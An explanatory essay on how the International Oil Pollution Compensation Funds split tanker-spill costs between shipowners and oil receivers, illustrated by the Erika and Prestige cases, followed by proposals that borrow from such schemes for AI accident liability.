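# The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds as a model for AI catastrophe liability

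## How shipowners and oil companies share the cost of a tanker spill

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) are two intergovernmental organisations, based in London, that compensate people and governments for damage from tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance does not cover the whole loss. Companies that receive oil by sea finance them. *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (IOPC Funds, 2025), the official edition of the treaties behind the Funds, reports that by 2025 they had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid about 1 billion US dollars. They exist because a single ship can do more damage than its owner could pay for. A very large accident involving an AI system would pose the same problem, and the Funds are one working solution.

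### From the Torrey Canyon to three layers of cover

On 18 March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground on the Seven Stones reef off Cornwall. It lost its entire cargo of 119,000 tonnes of Kuwaiti crude over the next twelve days, and the oil reached south-west England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. The British government spent more than £3 million on the response and the French government spent 38.3 million francs, according to IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021), a booklet published jointly with the shipowners' insurers.

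Getting that money back was very hard. The US-based owners denied liability and blamed the pollution on the British decision to bomb the wreck. The government could not prove negligence or unseaworthiness, as the law then required, and the owners had no assets in Britain or France that could be seized to enforce a judgment. A US court awarded 50 dollars, the value of a surviving lifeboat. Years later, the two governments forced a settlement of about £1.5 million each, but only by arresting sister ships in Singapore and Rotterdam.

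In 1968, before governments had finished negotiating a treaty, seven oil companies that ran tankers set up a voluntary agreement called TOVALOP. Its members accepted liability for spills without proof of fault, up to an amount that rose with the ship's tonnage. Cargo owners added a second contract, CRISTAL, which paid for damage above the TOVALOP limits. Both schemes closed in 1997, after treaties had replaced them.

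In May 1967, the United Nations' shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), held a special meeting at the request of the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, which led to two treaties on sharing the cost of tanker spills. The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 made the tanker's owner liable without proof of fault and, in return, limited the amount owed. The Fund Convention of 1971 set up a fund to pay above that limit, with oil companies taking on much of the cost. In its preamble, governments stated that oil cargo interests should carry part of the cost, victims should receive full compensation, and shipowners should get some relief from the burden of the 1969 treaty.

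In 1992, governments replaced both treaties with new versions, which have been in force since 1996. The preamble to the 1992 fund protocol, reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, restates the principle that the two industries share the cost. The Erika spill of 1999 and the Prestige spill of 2002 led to increases in the compensation available. IMO's Legal Committee raised the limits by about half for incidents from 1 November 2003, and a protocol of May 2003 created the Supplementary Fund, an optional extra layer of compensation that started in March 2005.

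The treaties express all limits in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account. One SDR was worth about 1.33 US dollars in March 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Ceiling for one incident, including the layers above it in this table |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | The shipowner and its insurer | SDR 4.51 million to SDR 89.77 million, depending on the ship's size |
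| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in all member states | SDR 203 million |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in the states that opted in | SDR 750 million |

Fewer states have joined each successive layer. According to IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025), 145 states had ratified or acceded to the 1992 Civil Liability Convention by 31 March 2025, 122 to the 1992 Fund Convention and 33 to the Supplementary Fund protocol, which provides the third layer. IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the Solomon Islands opted to join the protocol that November. Two of the world's largest oil importers remain outside the 1992 Fund. The United States has its own legislation and national fund, and China has accepted the Fund Convention for Hong Kong only.

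### What the shipowner owes

Liability under the Civil Liability Convention is strict, which means that a claimant has to show damage from the ship's oil but no fault on anyone's part. The owner escapes only by proving one of the following:

- the damage resulted from an act of war or from an exceptional and irresistible natural event;
- a third party caused all of it on purpose, for instance by sabotage;
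- a public authority caused all of it by neglecting lights or other navigational aids.

An owner may also escape, wholly or in part, against a particular claimant whose own negligence or deliberate act contributed to that claimant's loss.

The shipowner is strictly liable for a spill, and in return that liability is capped. The cap is 4.51 million SDR for ships of up to 5,000 gross tons and rises by 631 SDR for each further ton, to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. States can raise these figures through an IMO committee without negotiating a new treaty, but no limit may exceed three times its 1992 level. The maximum in 1992 was 59.7 million SDR, so the committee could raise it to at most 179.1 million SDR, roughly double the current figure.

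An owner loses the cap on its liability if the damage resulted from its personal act or omission, committed with intent to cause such damage or "recklessly and with knowledge that such damage would ...". Ordinary carelessness is not enough, and a crew member's recklessness does not count because the conduct must be the owner's own. A claimant who proves intent or recklessness of this kind by the owner can pursue the owner's other assets, but these may be worth little if the owner is a company whose only ship has sunk.

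The convention also directs claims to the ship's registered owner, which lawyers call channelling. Victims can bring claims under the convention only against the owner, and the convention bars pollution claims of any kind against the owner's servants and agents, the crew, the pilot, any charterer, manager or operator of the ship, salvors, and people taking measures to prevent pollution. These people lose their protection under the same test of intent or recklessness that removes the owner's liability limit. The list does not include the cargo owner or the shipbuilder, so national law may still allow claims against them. The shipowner keeps any right it has under national law to recover what it has paid from third parties.

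Channelling liability to the shipowner does little for victims if the owner cannot pay. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must therefore have insurance or another financial guarantee up to the owner's liability limit, and must carry a certificate of that cover. Member states may not let these tankers trade under their flag without a certificate, and they must check the cover of any that use their ports, wherever they are registered. Most owners buy cover from a P&I (protection and indemnity) club, a mutual insurer owned by the shipowners it insures.

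Victims can claim directly against the insurer. The insurer can cap its liability at the treaty limit even if the owner has lost the right to do so, and it can refuse to pay if the owner caused the pollution by wilful misconduct. It cannot rely on the owner's bankruptcy or on defences it would have had only against the owner, such as a breach of the policy's terms. Claims go to the courts of the state where the damage occurred, and other member states must recognise the judgment. A government in Britain's position in 1967 would therefore no longer have to pursue sister ships around the world. Claimants must sue within three years of the damage and within six years of the incident.

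The system depends on reliable insurance certificates. In November 2024 the governing bodies of the IOPC Funds (2024) adopted resolutions on the risk from uninsured and unsafe ships, and a wreck off Oman in 2026 was an example of that risk.

### What counts as damage, and when the 1992 Fund pays

The owner and the Funds both pay for what the treaties call pollution damage, which means loss or damage outside the ship caused by contamination from its oil, plus the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or reduce that damage. A fisher can claim for oiled nets and lost catches, and a seaside hotelier can claim for lost income. A government can recover its clean-up costs. It can also recover the cost of preventive measures when no oil escaped, provided there was a grave and imminent threat of pollution damage.

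The definition is much narrower for damage to the environment itself. Apart from lost profits, compensation covers only the costs of reasonable measures of reinstatement that someone has taken or will take. A state can recover the cost of restoring a salt marsh, but not the estimated value of dead seabirds. Where a habitat cannot be restored, the public bears that part of the loss.

The treaties also apply only to persistent oil, such as crude and heavy fuel oil, from seagoing vessels built or adapted to carry oil in bulk, and only where it does damage in a member state's territory, territorial sea or exclusive economic zone. In March 2025 the tanker Stena Immaculate was in a collision off the English coast. The ship was of the right kind and Britain was a member, but Marine Link's *IOPC Funds Not Relevant to Stena Immaculate Collision* (2025) reports the Funds' statement that the 1992 treaties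 would not cover any claims because the ship was reportedly carrying jet fuel, which is not persistent.

The 1992 Fund pays people who cannot get full compensation from the shipowner or its insurer. This happens when the damage exceeds the owner's liability limit, when the owner cannot pay and the insurance is too small, or when the owner is exempt from liability, as after an exceptional natural disaster or an act of sabotage. If the owner is exempt, the Fund pays all of the compensation. The Fund has an assembly of all member states, a 15-state committee that approves settlements, and a secretariat of fewer than thirty people. It settles most claims out of court.

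Neither the shipowner nor the 1992 Fund pays for a spill caused by an act of war. The Caroline Bezengi, a 25-year-old tanker under sanctions with an estimated 800,000 barrels of Russian oil on board, ran aground off Oman on 30 June 2026, three weeks after what maritime sources described as an apparent blast off Yemen. No recognised Western insurer covered the ship, and although Oman is a member of the 1992 Fund, the Funds told Reuters that they would not be involved in the clean-up costs because the incident was being treated as an "act of war", according to Marine Link's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026).

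Nobody had claimed an attack by then. *Two Slicks Appear in Gulf as Huge Oil Spill off Oman* (Tabrizy, Cartier and Saul, 2026) reported two days later that there was no established link to the war with Iran, although the ship had also loaded at a Russian port within reach of the war in Ukraine. Under the treaties, neither the owner nor the Fund owes anything if the blast was an act of war. If it was sabotage by a third party outside any war, the owner is still exempt, but the Fund has to pay up to 203 million SDR.

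### The levy on oil receivers

Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of contributing oil in a year in a member state pays into the Fund. Contributing oil means crude and heavy fuel oil that arrives by sea. Each delivery into storage counts, wherever the oil was loaded and even if it will travel on by ship or pipeline. Governments report who received the oil and how much, and the Fund invoices the receivers directly. A state is not liable for a company's unpaid contributions unless it has voluntarily accepted that liability.

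Every contributor to a given levy pays the same rate per tonne. The rate does not depend on the flag of the ship that spilled, who owned its cargo, or how carefully the contributor chooses tankers. A refinery in Japan therefore helps pay for a spill off Spain.

The 1992 Fund collects most of its money after a spill. A General Fund pays for administration and for the first 4 million SDR that the 1992 Fund owes on any incident. For larger amounts, the member states open a Major Claims Fund for that spill and, as claims come in, levy the companies that received oil in the calendar year before it. These levies can continue for years. For the Bow Jubail spill of June 2018, the IOPC Funds (2025) levied a further £6.5 million, due by 1 March 2026, based on oil received in 2017. Any surplus goes back to the contributors. After the Nakhodka spill of January 1997, the 1992 Fund levied £78 million and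 later returned £38.3 million.

The Supplementary Fund works in much the same way, except that each member state counts as receiving at least one million tonnes of oil, and a state whose companies receive less must cover the shortfall with public money. Ten states fell short in 2024, according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026). None of them has been billed for claims, because no spill has yet reached the third layer.

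### STOPIA and TOPIA

The Supplementary Fund upset the original bargain because the oil industry alone would finance it. The main group of P&I clubs, which insures about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage, responded with two agreements under which shipowners refund part of what the Funds pay. Under the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), the owner of a small tanker reimburses the 1992 Fund until the owner's side has paid a total of 20 million SDR, even though the ship's treaty limit is lower. The treaty limit reaches 20 million SDR at about 29,500 gross tons, so STOPIA affects only smaller tankers. Under the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), the owner refunds half of whatever the Supplementary Fund pays.

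Both agreements are voluntary contracts. They don't change victims' rights under the treaties, and the owner of a ship outside them refunds nothing. Participation is still wide. STOPIA covered 7,814 ships at the time of the Funds' November 2025 meetings, and clubs in the main group insured all but 217 of them, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. After the tanker Terranova sank in the Philippines in 2024, early estimates put the claims above the owner's treaty limit. The ship's P&I club would pay first, up to the STOPIA figure, and the 1992 Fund would pay after that, according to Comité Maritime International's *Highlights from the November 2024 sessions of the governing bodies*.

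### A spill of 300 million SDR

Suppose that a tanker of 40,000 gross tons broke up in 2025 off the coast of a state that belongs to all three layers, and that the accepted claims came to 300 million SDR. The owner's limit is 4.51 million SDR plus 631 SDR for each of the 35,000 tons above 5,000:

4,510,000 + (631 × 35,000) = 26,595,000 SDR

The P&I club pays the owner's limit of 26.6 million SDR. The 1992 Fund adds 176.4 million, which brings the total to that fund's ceiling of 203 million, and the Supplementary Fund pays the remaining 97 million, so every claimant receives the full amount. STOPIA has no effect because the owner's limit is above 20 million SDR. Under TOPIA, the owner's side refunds the Supplementary Fund 48.5 million, half of what it paid.

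| Who pays | Paid to victims (million SDR) | Final cost after the TOPIA refund (million SDR) |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and P&I club | 26.6 | 75.1 |
| 1992 Fund | 176.4 | 176.4 |
| Supplementary Fund | 97.0 | 48.5 |
| Total | 300.0 | 300.0 |

Shipowners end up paying a quarter of the bill and oil receivers pay the rest. In a state without the third layer, compensation would be capped at 203 million SDR of the 300 million SDR in claims. The Fund would then have to pro-rate, paying every claimant the same percentage of their accepted loss, about 68%. A fisher with an accepted loss of £10,000 would get roughly £6,770.

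Receivers pay little per tonne. Companies in the 1992 Fund's member states received 1,445,223,684 tonnes of contributing oil in 2024, the year that would count for a spill in 2025. At the December 2025 exchange rate, when 4 million SDR was worth about £4.09 million, the 1992 Fund's share is about £180 million, or 12.5 pence a tonne. The Supplementary Fund's share is about £99 million, spread over a smaller total of 888,670,566 tonnes, which is 11.2 pence a tonne, or 5.6 pence after the refund. A refinery in a Supplementary Fund state that received 10 million tonnes would pay about £1.8 million in all after the refund, which is 18 pence a tonne, or between two and three pence a barrel.

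Contributors have paid sums of roughly this size before, though never for the third layer. For the 2007 Hebei Spirit spill off South Korea, the 1992 Fund levied £131.5 million in three instalments between 2008 and 2012, about 8.6 pence a tonne in total. It later returned £7.3 million.

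## What the Erika, the Prestige and later spills showed

The Erika spill off Brittany in 1999 and the Prestige spill off Galicia in 2002 tested the system before its third layer existed. For each spill, the owner and the 1992 Fund together could pay at most 135 million SDR. That was enough for the Erika only because two large claimants let the others be paid first. For the Prestige, it was about a tenth of what the Spanish courts later awarded.

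### The Erika claims

The Erika, a Maltese-flagged tanker built in 1975, sank on 12 December 1999 on its way from Dunkirk to Livorno. The French oil company Total had chartered it to carry heavy fuel oil. About 19,800 tonnes escaped and oiled some 400 kilometres of coast, according to the IOPC Funds' *Sinistres dont les FIPOL ont à connaître* (2013). The owner's liability was limited to €12.8 million, and the 1992 Fund could bring total compensation to €184.8 million.

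The Fund had to start paying before it knew the total value of the claims. In June 2000 a French finance ministry study estimated the tourism industry's admissible losses alone at between 800 million and 1.5 billion francs (€122 million to €229 million), as the IOPC Funds (2002) later reported. To keep money back for late claimants, the Fund pro-rated its payments, starting at 50%, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Erika claims limited*. It raised the percentage as the total became clearer, in steps given in a government answer to France's Assemblée nationale.

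| Date of decision | Share of accepted loss paid |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 50% |
| January 2001 | 60% |
| June 2001 | 80% |
| April 2003 | 100% |

A hotelier with an accepted loss of €10,000 could expect €8,000 by the second half of 2001 but had to wait until 2003 for the other €2,000.

The French state was claiming €191 million for the Erika spill and Total €143 million. The other claimants could be paid in full only because the state and Total undertook not to claim until everyone else had been fully compensated, with the state to be paid before Total. In April 2003 the Fund's director estimated, on cautious assumptions, that the other claims would come to about €176 million. This was just under the €185 million ceiling, so the director raised the payment level to 100%, as IOPC Funds' *Incidents involving the 1992 Fund* (2003) explains. If the state and Total had ranked equally with the others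 and proved their claims in full, claims would have totalled about €510 million and everyone would have received roughly 36%.

Payment was still slow. By 23 April 2003, forty months after the spill, 6,700 claimants had asked for €197 million, almost two-thirds of it for tourism losses. The Fund and the owner's insurer had paid 5,184 of them a total of €64 million. Part of the gap came from hard bargaining over amounts. Experts had by then assessed €165 million of claims and valued them at €92 million. Missing evidence also contributed to the gap. The Fund could not assess 328 claims from salt producers until they supplied technical data, and some of those claims also had to wait for a court expert to decide whether anyone could have made safe salt in 2000. The French government filled some of the gap by paying about €17 million to fishers, salt producers and tourism businesses through its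 own schemes.

Erika claimants had three years to sue, which pushed some into court while they were still negotiating. About 600 sued in all. The last action, for €87,467, lapsed after ten years without activity, and the Funds closed the case almost sixteen years after the ship sank (IOPC Funds, 2015).

### How French courts reached Total

The Erika's registered owner was Tevere Shipping, a Maltese company. Other companies managed the ship commercially and technically, the Italian classification society RINA certified its condition, and Total chartered it. Because of channelling, victims could pursue Total, by far the richest company involved, only if it had acted intentionally or recklessly.

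French prosecutors brought criminal charges for pollution, and victims joined the case to seek damages, as French procedure allows. The trial court convicted Total, RINA and the heads of the owning and managing companies, and held that the treaty protected none of them. In 2010 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the convictions but decided that Total, as charterer, owed no damages. On 25 September 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, reversed the ruling on damages and made Total jointly liable with the other three.

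The two higher courts disagreed about what counts as recklessness. Total had a procedure, known as vetting, for inspecting ships before it hired them. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, the courts found that a proper inspection would have shown that the Erika was unfit for Atlantic storms and that its class certificate had not been renewed beyond two months. The appeal judges had treated the inspection failure as negligence because Total did not know that pollution was probable. The Court of Cassation held that they were wrong to find no recklessness. That reading helps victims a great deal because it treats a badly run inspection as close to conscious risk-taking, which makes a charterer's protection much less certain than the treaty's wording suggests.

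The Court of Cassation upheld awards of €203.8 million. Of this, €165.4 million was for material losses and €34.1 million for moral damage, such as harm to a town's reputation. The remaining €4.3 million was for harm to nature itself, which the treaties do not cover. The judgment did not bind the 1992 Fund, which had taken no part in the criminal case. Total had already paid much of the bill. In 2010, The Maritime Executive reported that Total had paid victims some $200 million, and that the company's lawyers put its total spending on compensation and repair at €370 million.

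So channelling did not protect a rich company behind a poor shipowner. In the same judgment, the court also widened the treaty's protection by accepting that it can in principle cover a classification society. RINA lost that protection only because the court found that it had been reckless too.

### The Prestige claims

The Prestige broke in two and sank off Spain on 19 November 2002 while carrying 70,000 tonnes of fuel oil from St Petersburg to the Far East, according to the Court of Appeal's *Judgment Summary* (2024). Atlántico's *El Supremo británico reconoce el derecho de la aseguradora del Prestige* (2026) reports that more than 63,000 tonnes escaped, which is about three times as much as from the Erika. Less money was available in euros than for the Erika because the exchange rate had moved. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited* put the total at €171.5 million,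 including about €25 million from the ship's insurer, the London P&I Club.

The Fund first set the payment level for the Prestige spill at 15%. The French environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature, but later awards suggest that the Fund was right to be cautious. In December 2018 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the captain, Apostolos Mangouras, and the London Club to pay more than €1.5 billion to Spain, France, the Galician authorities and 269 other claimants (Insurance Journal, *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill*, 2018). The compensation available under the treaties was about 11% of that sum.

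The captain could not pay the €1.5 billion award, so recovering the money depended on the Club. The Spanish courts capped the Club's share at $1 billion, which was roughly the size of its cover and far above the treaty limit. In March 2019 a Spanish court allowed Spain and France to seek €855 million from the Club.

### The fight with the London Club

The Club's defence rested on two clauses in the owner's policy. One required all disputes to go to arbitration in London. The other, known as "pay to be paid", meant that the Club owed third parties nothing until the owner had paid them. If the owner cannot pay, the second clause leaves victims with no claim on the insurance. The Civil Liability Convention stops an insurer from using such a clause against treaty claims, but Spain and France were seeking far more than the treaty limit, and the clause could still apply to the amount above it.

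In February 2013 an arbitrator in London agreed that the two states had to arbitrate and that the Club owed them nothing until the owner paid. An English court gave the award the force of a judgment. When Spain later asked the English courts to recognise the Spanish judgment under EU rules, the EU's Court of Justice sided with Spain, according to Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim* (2022). The English High Court still refused, holding that the EU court had not settled whether an arbitration award, rather than a court judgment, could block recognition. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court held that it had no jurisdiction to hear a further appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association*.

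The Club asked two more arbitrators to order Spain and France to compensate it because they had sued in the Spanish courts, and in 2023 both agreed. According to the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain and another v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual*, the Court of Appeal set those awards aside because it found that arbitrators lacked the power to make them. On 28 October 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the Club. Atlántico reported that the judgment recognises the Club's right to compensation but does not set an amount. Spain therefore cannot collect the €855 million in England and may have to pay the ship's insurer.

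Law360's *Insurers Gain Route To 'Neutralize' Hostile Foreign Judgments* describes the ruling as giving London insurers more protection against claimants who ignore arbitration clauses. Money beyond the treaty limit is very hard for victims to get. The French claimants got it from an oil company with assets in France and a reputation to protect. Spain won a judgment several times larger against an insurer in London but, after 24 years, has been unable to enforce it there.

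Attempts to recover money from the classification society have so far failed. Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had certified the Prestige, in the United States and lost. The 1992 Fund sued ABS in Bordeaux in 2012 and is still seeking €14.4 million that it paid to French claimants and the Portuguese state. ABS cited the Erika ruling that a classification society can invoke the treaty's protection. In February 2025 the Bordeaux court held that the treaty's six-year time limit applied and that the Fund had sued too late, according to IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the April 2025 Sessions* (2025). The Fund's member states authorised an appeal.

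### Would the higher limits have been enough?

The higher limits agreed after the Erika took effect almost a year too late for the Prestige. The 15% payment level was then a strong argument for a much larger sum, and governments adopted the Supplementary Fund protocol six months after the ship sank.

At the exchange rate used for the Prestige, the 750 million SDR now available in states with all three layers would have been worth about €950 million. That would have paid every Erika claim in full, including those of Total and the French state. It would have covered less than two-thirds of the Spanish award, although the Funds might have rejected some of what the Spanish courts accepted. A state with only the first two layers would have had about €258 million, or 17% of the award.

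According to IOPC Funds, the Supplementary Fund had paid no claims by April 2025, twenty years after it opened. Its ability to raise several hundred million pounds from oil receivers is therefore untested.

### The record since, and its weak points

The financing works for ordinary spills. The Funds have paid about $1 billion in compensation for nearly 160 incidents, an average of about $6 million each, so most cases have been far smaller than the Erika. The 1992 Fund had fourteen active incidents in April 2025. It levied £63 million for 2024, or about 4.2 pence per tonne of oil, compared with nothing in 2020, and had collected 96% of the 2024 contributions by the end of April 2025.

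Payment can still take years. The Agia Zoni II sank near Athens in September 2017. By April 2025 the Fund had approved 418 of the 425 claims but paid only 192 of them, for a total of €16.9 million. One reason is a criminal case. Greek judges sent five people to trial, including two crew members and a representative of a clean-up company, on charges that they sank the ship or arranged its sinking to earn fees for cleaning up the oil. The Fund's lawyers advised it to pay nothing more to one of the accused parties until the trial was over.

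Disputes also arise over the treaty's definitions. After the barge Redfferm sank at Lagos in 2009, a group of 102 communities sued, and they later raised their claim to $92 million. The Fund refused to pay, reasoning that the barge was not a "ship" under the treaty because there was no evidence it had ever made a sea voyage. The case was still before the Nigerian courts in 2025.

A larger problem is the growing number of tankers without reliable insurance. At the April 2025 meetings, member states noted a study that had identified P&I cover for 63.5% of the world's crude, product and chemical tankers and found no information on the other 36.5%. Some of those may still be insured. The main P&I clubs insure about 90% of tanker tonnage, and this figure may be higher partly because uninsured ships tend to be small. Certificates can also be unreliable. One government described a cargo ship whose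 insurer's website showed a valid policy before an accident. Afterwards the insurer said it had cancelled the policy a month earlier, and the port authority had to remove the wreck.

Sanctions on Russian oil have made this worse by driving many tankers away from the main insurance clubs. Some Russian insurers are themselves under sanctions, so claimants in some countries might be unable to accept their money. The Fund Convention has no exemption for sanctioned cargo. If the owner and insurer of such a ship fail to pay, the 1992 Fund has to cover the owner's share of compensation as well as its own, and oil receivers in the member states bear a cost that the treaties assign to shipowners.

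The levy in turn depends on governments reporting who received how much oil. In April 2025, sixteen member states had reports or contributions outstanding, and the Fund had issued invoices for Panama, Syria and four other states under a newer rule meant to encourage reporting. The Fund now checks reported tonnages against commercial shipping data. It can also suspend compensation to public bodies in a defaulting state until the state complies. Private victims there keep their right to compensation, which is fair to them but weakens the sanction.

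### Does the scheme encourage care?

Economists who study liability object that capping an owner's liability weakens its incentive to prevent spills. An owner who must pay for all the damage it causes has reason to spend on safety until another euro of precaution saves less than a euro of expected damage. Suppose that €1 million of repairs would have cut the chance of a spill like the Erika's by two percentage points. Based on the €129.7 million eventually paid in compensation, the repairs would have prevented about €2.6 million in expected damage (0.02 × 129.7). But they would have reduced the owner's expected liability, which was capped at €12.8 million, by only about €260,000, so an owner who looked only at liability would not have made them.

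Channelling removes pressure from other people who could prevent a spill. A charterer decides whether to hire an old ship and a manager decides how to maintain it, yet victims cannot sue either for ordinary carelessness. The flat levy has a similar effect on oil companies, because a refiner that rejected the Erika paid the same rate per tonne for the spill as one that would have hired it.

Several facts weaken this criticism. The owner can lose its ship, and P&I clubs can charge riskier owners more or refuse to insure them. The 1992 Fund has also tried to recover its costs from those at fault. In December 2002 it sued eleven parties over the Erika, including four Total companies and three classification bodies. But such lawsuits are slow and uncertain. In October 2011 the Fund, Total, RINA and the insurer agreed to drop all their claims against one another.

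### The American alternative

After the Exxon Valdez spilled about 37,000 tonnes of crude in Alaska in 1989, the US Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which was tougher than the international treaties. Congress stayed out of the treaties partly because joining would have overridden state laws that imposed unlimited liability.

The Act also makes liability strict but limited, though its limits are higher and easier to break. In 2006 Congress set the limit for large double-hulled tankers at $1,900 per gross ton, and the Coast Guard has since raised it for inflation. Even at the 2006 rate, the limit for a tanker of 40,000 gross tons would be $76 million, compared with about $35 million under the Civil Liability Convention. The owner loses the limit if gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. States can still impose unlimited liability.

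Liability also extends beyond the shipowner to the ship's operator and, since 2011, to the owner of oil carried in most single-hulled tankers. Unlike the flat levy, this gives oil companies an incentive to avoid riskier ships, because they can be liable for a spill themselves. Government agencies can also obtain compensation for damaged natural resources, including the value lost before those resources recover.

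The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is a second source of compensation after the responsible party, and the 1990 Act allowed it to spend up to $1 billion on one incident. Claimants normally go to the responsible party first and can turn to the fund if they have no settlement after 90 days. Congress financed the fund mainly through a per-barrel oil tax, which is flat like the international levy.

### Why large spills became rare

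Spill counts show little sign that capping and channelling liability made shipping careless. According to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution federation, the number of spills of more than 700 tonnes fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine in the 1980s and fewer than two in the 2010s.

Double hulls explain only part of the fall in large spills. A double hull puts a second wall of steel between the cargo and the sea, so a minor collision or grounding may not release any oil. The 1990 Act made double hulls compulsory for new tankers in American trade, and IMO followed with a worldwide rule in 1992. About two-thirds of the fall in the yearly number of large spills happened before either rule existed. The later drop, from nine a year to fewer than two, is proportionally steeper, and double hulls probably contributed to it. After the Erika and again after the Prestige, governments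 brought forward the dates for retiring single-hulled tankers. Both ships had failed structurally in heavy weather, which a second hull alone does not prevent, so scrapping old ships may have mattered as much as the new design.

Inspections fit the earlier timing better. European port authorities began coordinating their checks on foreign ships in 1982, and new pollution rules for tankers took effect in 1983. Oil companies started sharing their vetting reports in the 1990s. But the amount of oil shipped by sea also fell in the early 1980s, and the Civil Liability Convention took effect in 1975. The dates alone are therefore not enough to separate the effect of safety rules from that of liability.

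Large spills became rare in both the United States and the treaty states, which suggests that the level of the liability cap mattered less than ship design and inspection. The comparison is not conclusive, though, because many of the same tankers serve both markets. An owner who improves a ship because of American liability also brings the safer ship to Europe and Asia.

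## What writers on AI liability take from the oil funds and similar schemes

Few writers on AI liability start from the oil funds. Those who want several layers of compensation for a very large AI accident usually take the idea from nuclear power, schemes that protect the customers of failed insurers, or P&I clubs. The plan that most clearly draws directly on the oil funds is more modest. It dates from early 2024, when the EU was finishing its AI Act, and proposes an EU fund for people injured by AI systems.

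### An EU fund for injuries

People hurt by an AI system may be unable to prove that it was defective or that anyone was at fault. EU product liability law also lets a manufacturer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale. The proposed fund would pay these people without requiring them to prove a defect. It draws on the oil funds, the nuclear liability treaties, New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, the American fund for victims of the 11 September attacks, a German fund for road accidents and a Dutch one for violent crime.

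It takes from the oil funds and the New Zealand scheme the rule that those who pay into a fund should benefit from the risk and be able to influence it. For AI, the contributors would be the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, because the AI Act makes providers responsible for meeting its safety requirements. If the provider is outside the EU, the distributor would pay instead.

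The rule only partly describes oil receivers. They benefit from the oil trade and can choose which ships to hire, but the shipowner controls the ship. An AI provider is therefore more like a shipowner than an oil receiver. The distributor is a closer match for the receiver because it brings in a risk from abroad and is located inside the member states, where governments can find it and bill it.

The fund would pay for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. One person would decide simple claims, using a list of injuries, and a panel of three would decide harder ones. The fund would not cover damaged property or lost income, such as the tourism losses that dominated the Erika claims or the business lost if an AI failure closed a port for a week, so victims would still have to go to court over those.

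The proposal grew out of a recommendation by EU experts on self-driving cars, and it is meant for victims such as a person injured in a crash, not for catastrophes. It includes no second layer of money beyond what the providers pay, and it leaves the effect on their incentive to prevent harm for economists to study.

### Insurance and its alternatives in Europe

Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, also draw on the oil pollution system, but on a different part of it, in response to two European proposals. In 2019 an EU expert group recommended strict liability for operators of technologies that could do significant harm, and said that compulsory insurance was more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, and rejected using a publicly funded compensation scheme to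 fill gaps in cover.

Faure and Li think this relies too heavily on insurance. Insurers have little data on AI accidents, so they may charge very high premiums or refuse cover. Companies in other new or specialised fields have found alternatives. Shipowners share the cost of oil pollution through P&I clubs, whose members have reason to watch one another. BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster and paid from its own resources.

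Both are ways for a liable company to find the money it owes. Unlike the Fund Convention, neither makes anyone else pay once that company has reached its limit.

### The nuclear model

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) looks for ways to compensate people for AI harms that cross borders. In the abstract, Tran promises lessons from international environmental regimes, but the paper's worked example of layered cover is nuclear power, and it does not mention the oil funds.

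Under the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, as Tran describes it, victims claim against the plant's operator without proving fault. The operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, national funds at least another €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million more. The first layer closely resembles the shipowner's, but governments rather than companies fund the other two.

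Tran doubts that governments should do the same for AI. Private companies build most of it for profit, and public cover could leave them with the gains and taxpayers with the losses. Channelling liability to one party is also harder. A nuclear plant has one operator with large assets, but an AI product may combine an American company's model with software from a small firm in another country. Tran calls choosing the right party to hold liable "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible" and does not propose a specific scheme.

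Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would make the frontier developer strictly liable for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would protect everyone else from claims. Lawmakers would define these events by, for example, the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would have to carry insurance, and its liability would be capped.

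These are the main features of the Civil Liability Convention, although Trout takes them from American nuclear law. A shipowner's limit can be far below the cost of a bad spill because the 1992 Fund pays further compensation. Trout would instead set the developer's cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets and use insurance to cover the difference. If a developer worth $30 billion caused $150 billion of damage, victims would receive at most $30 billion under unlimited liability without insurance, but $100 billion under a fully insured cap of that amount.

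Trout argues that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful and would only lead them to do less. That figure is about 200 times what the IOPC Funds have paid out in their history, and the plan's weak point is that insurers may not be able to cover anything close to it. Trout looks to the government for risks that insurers cannot cover.

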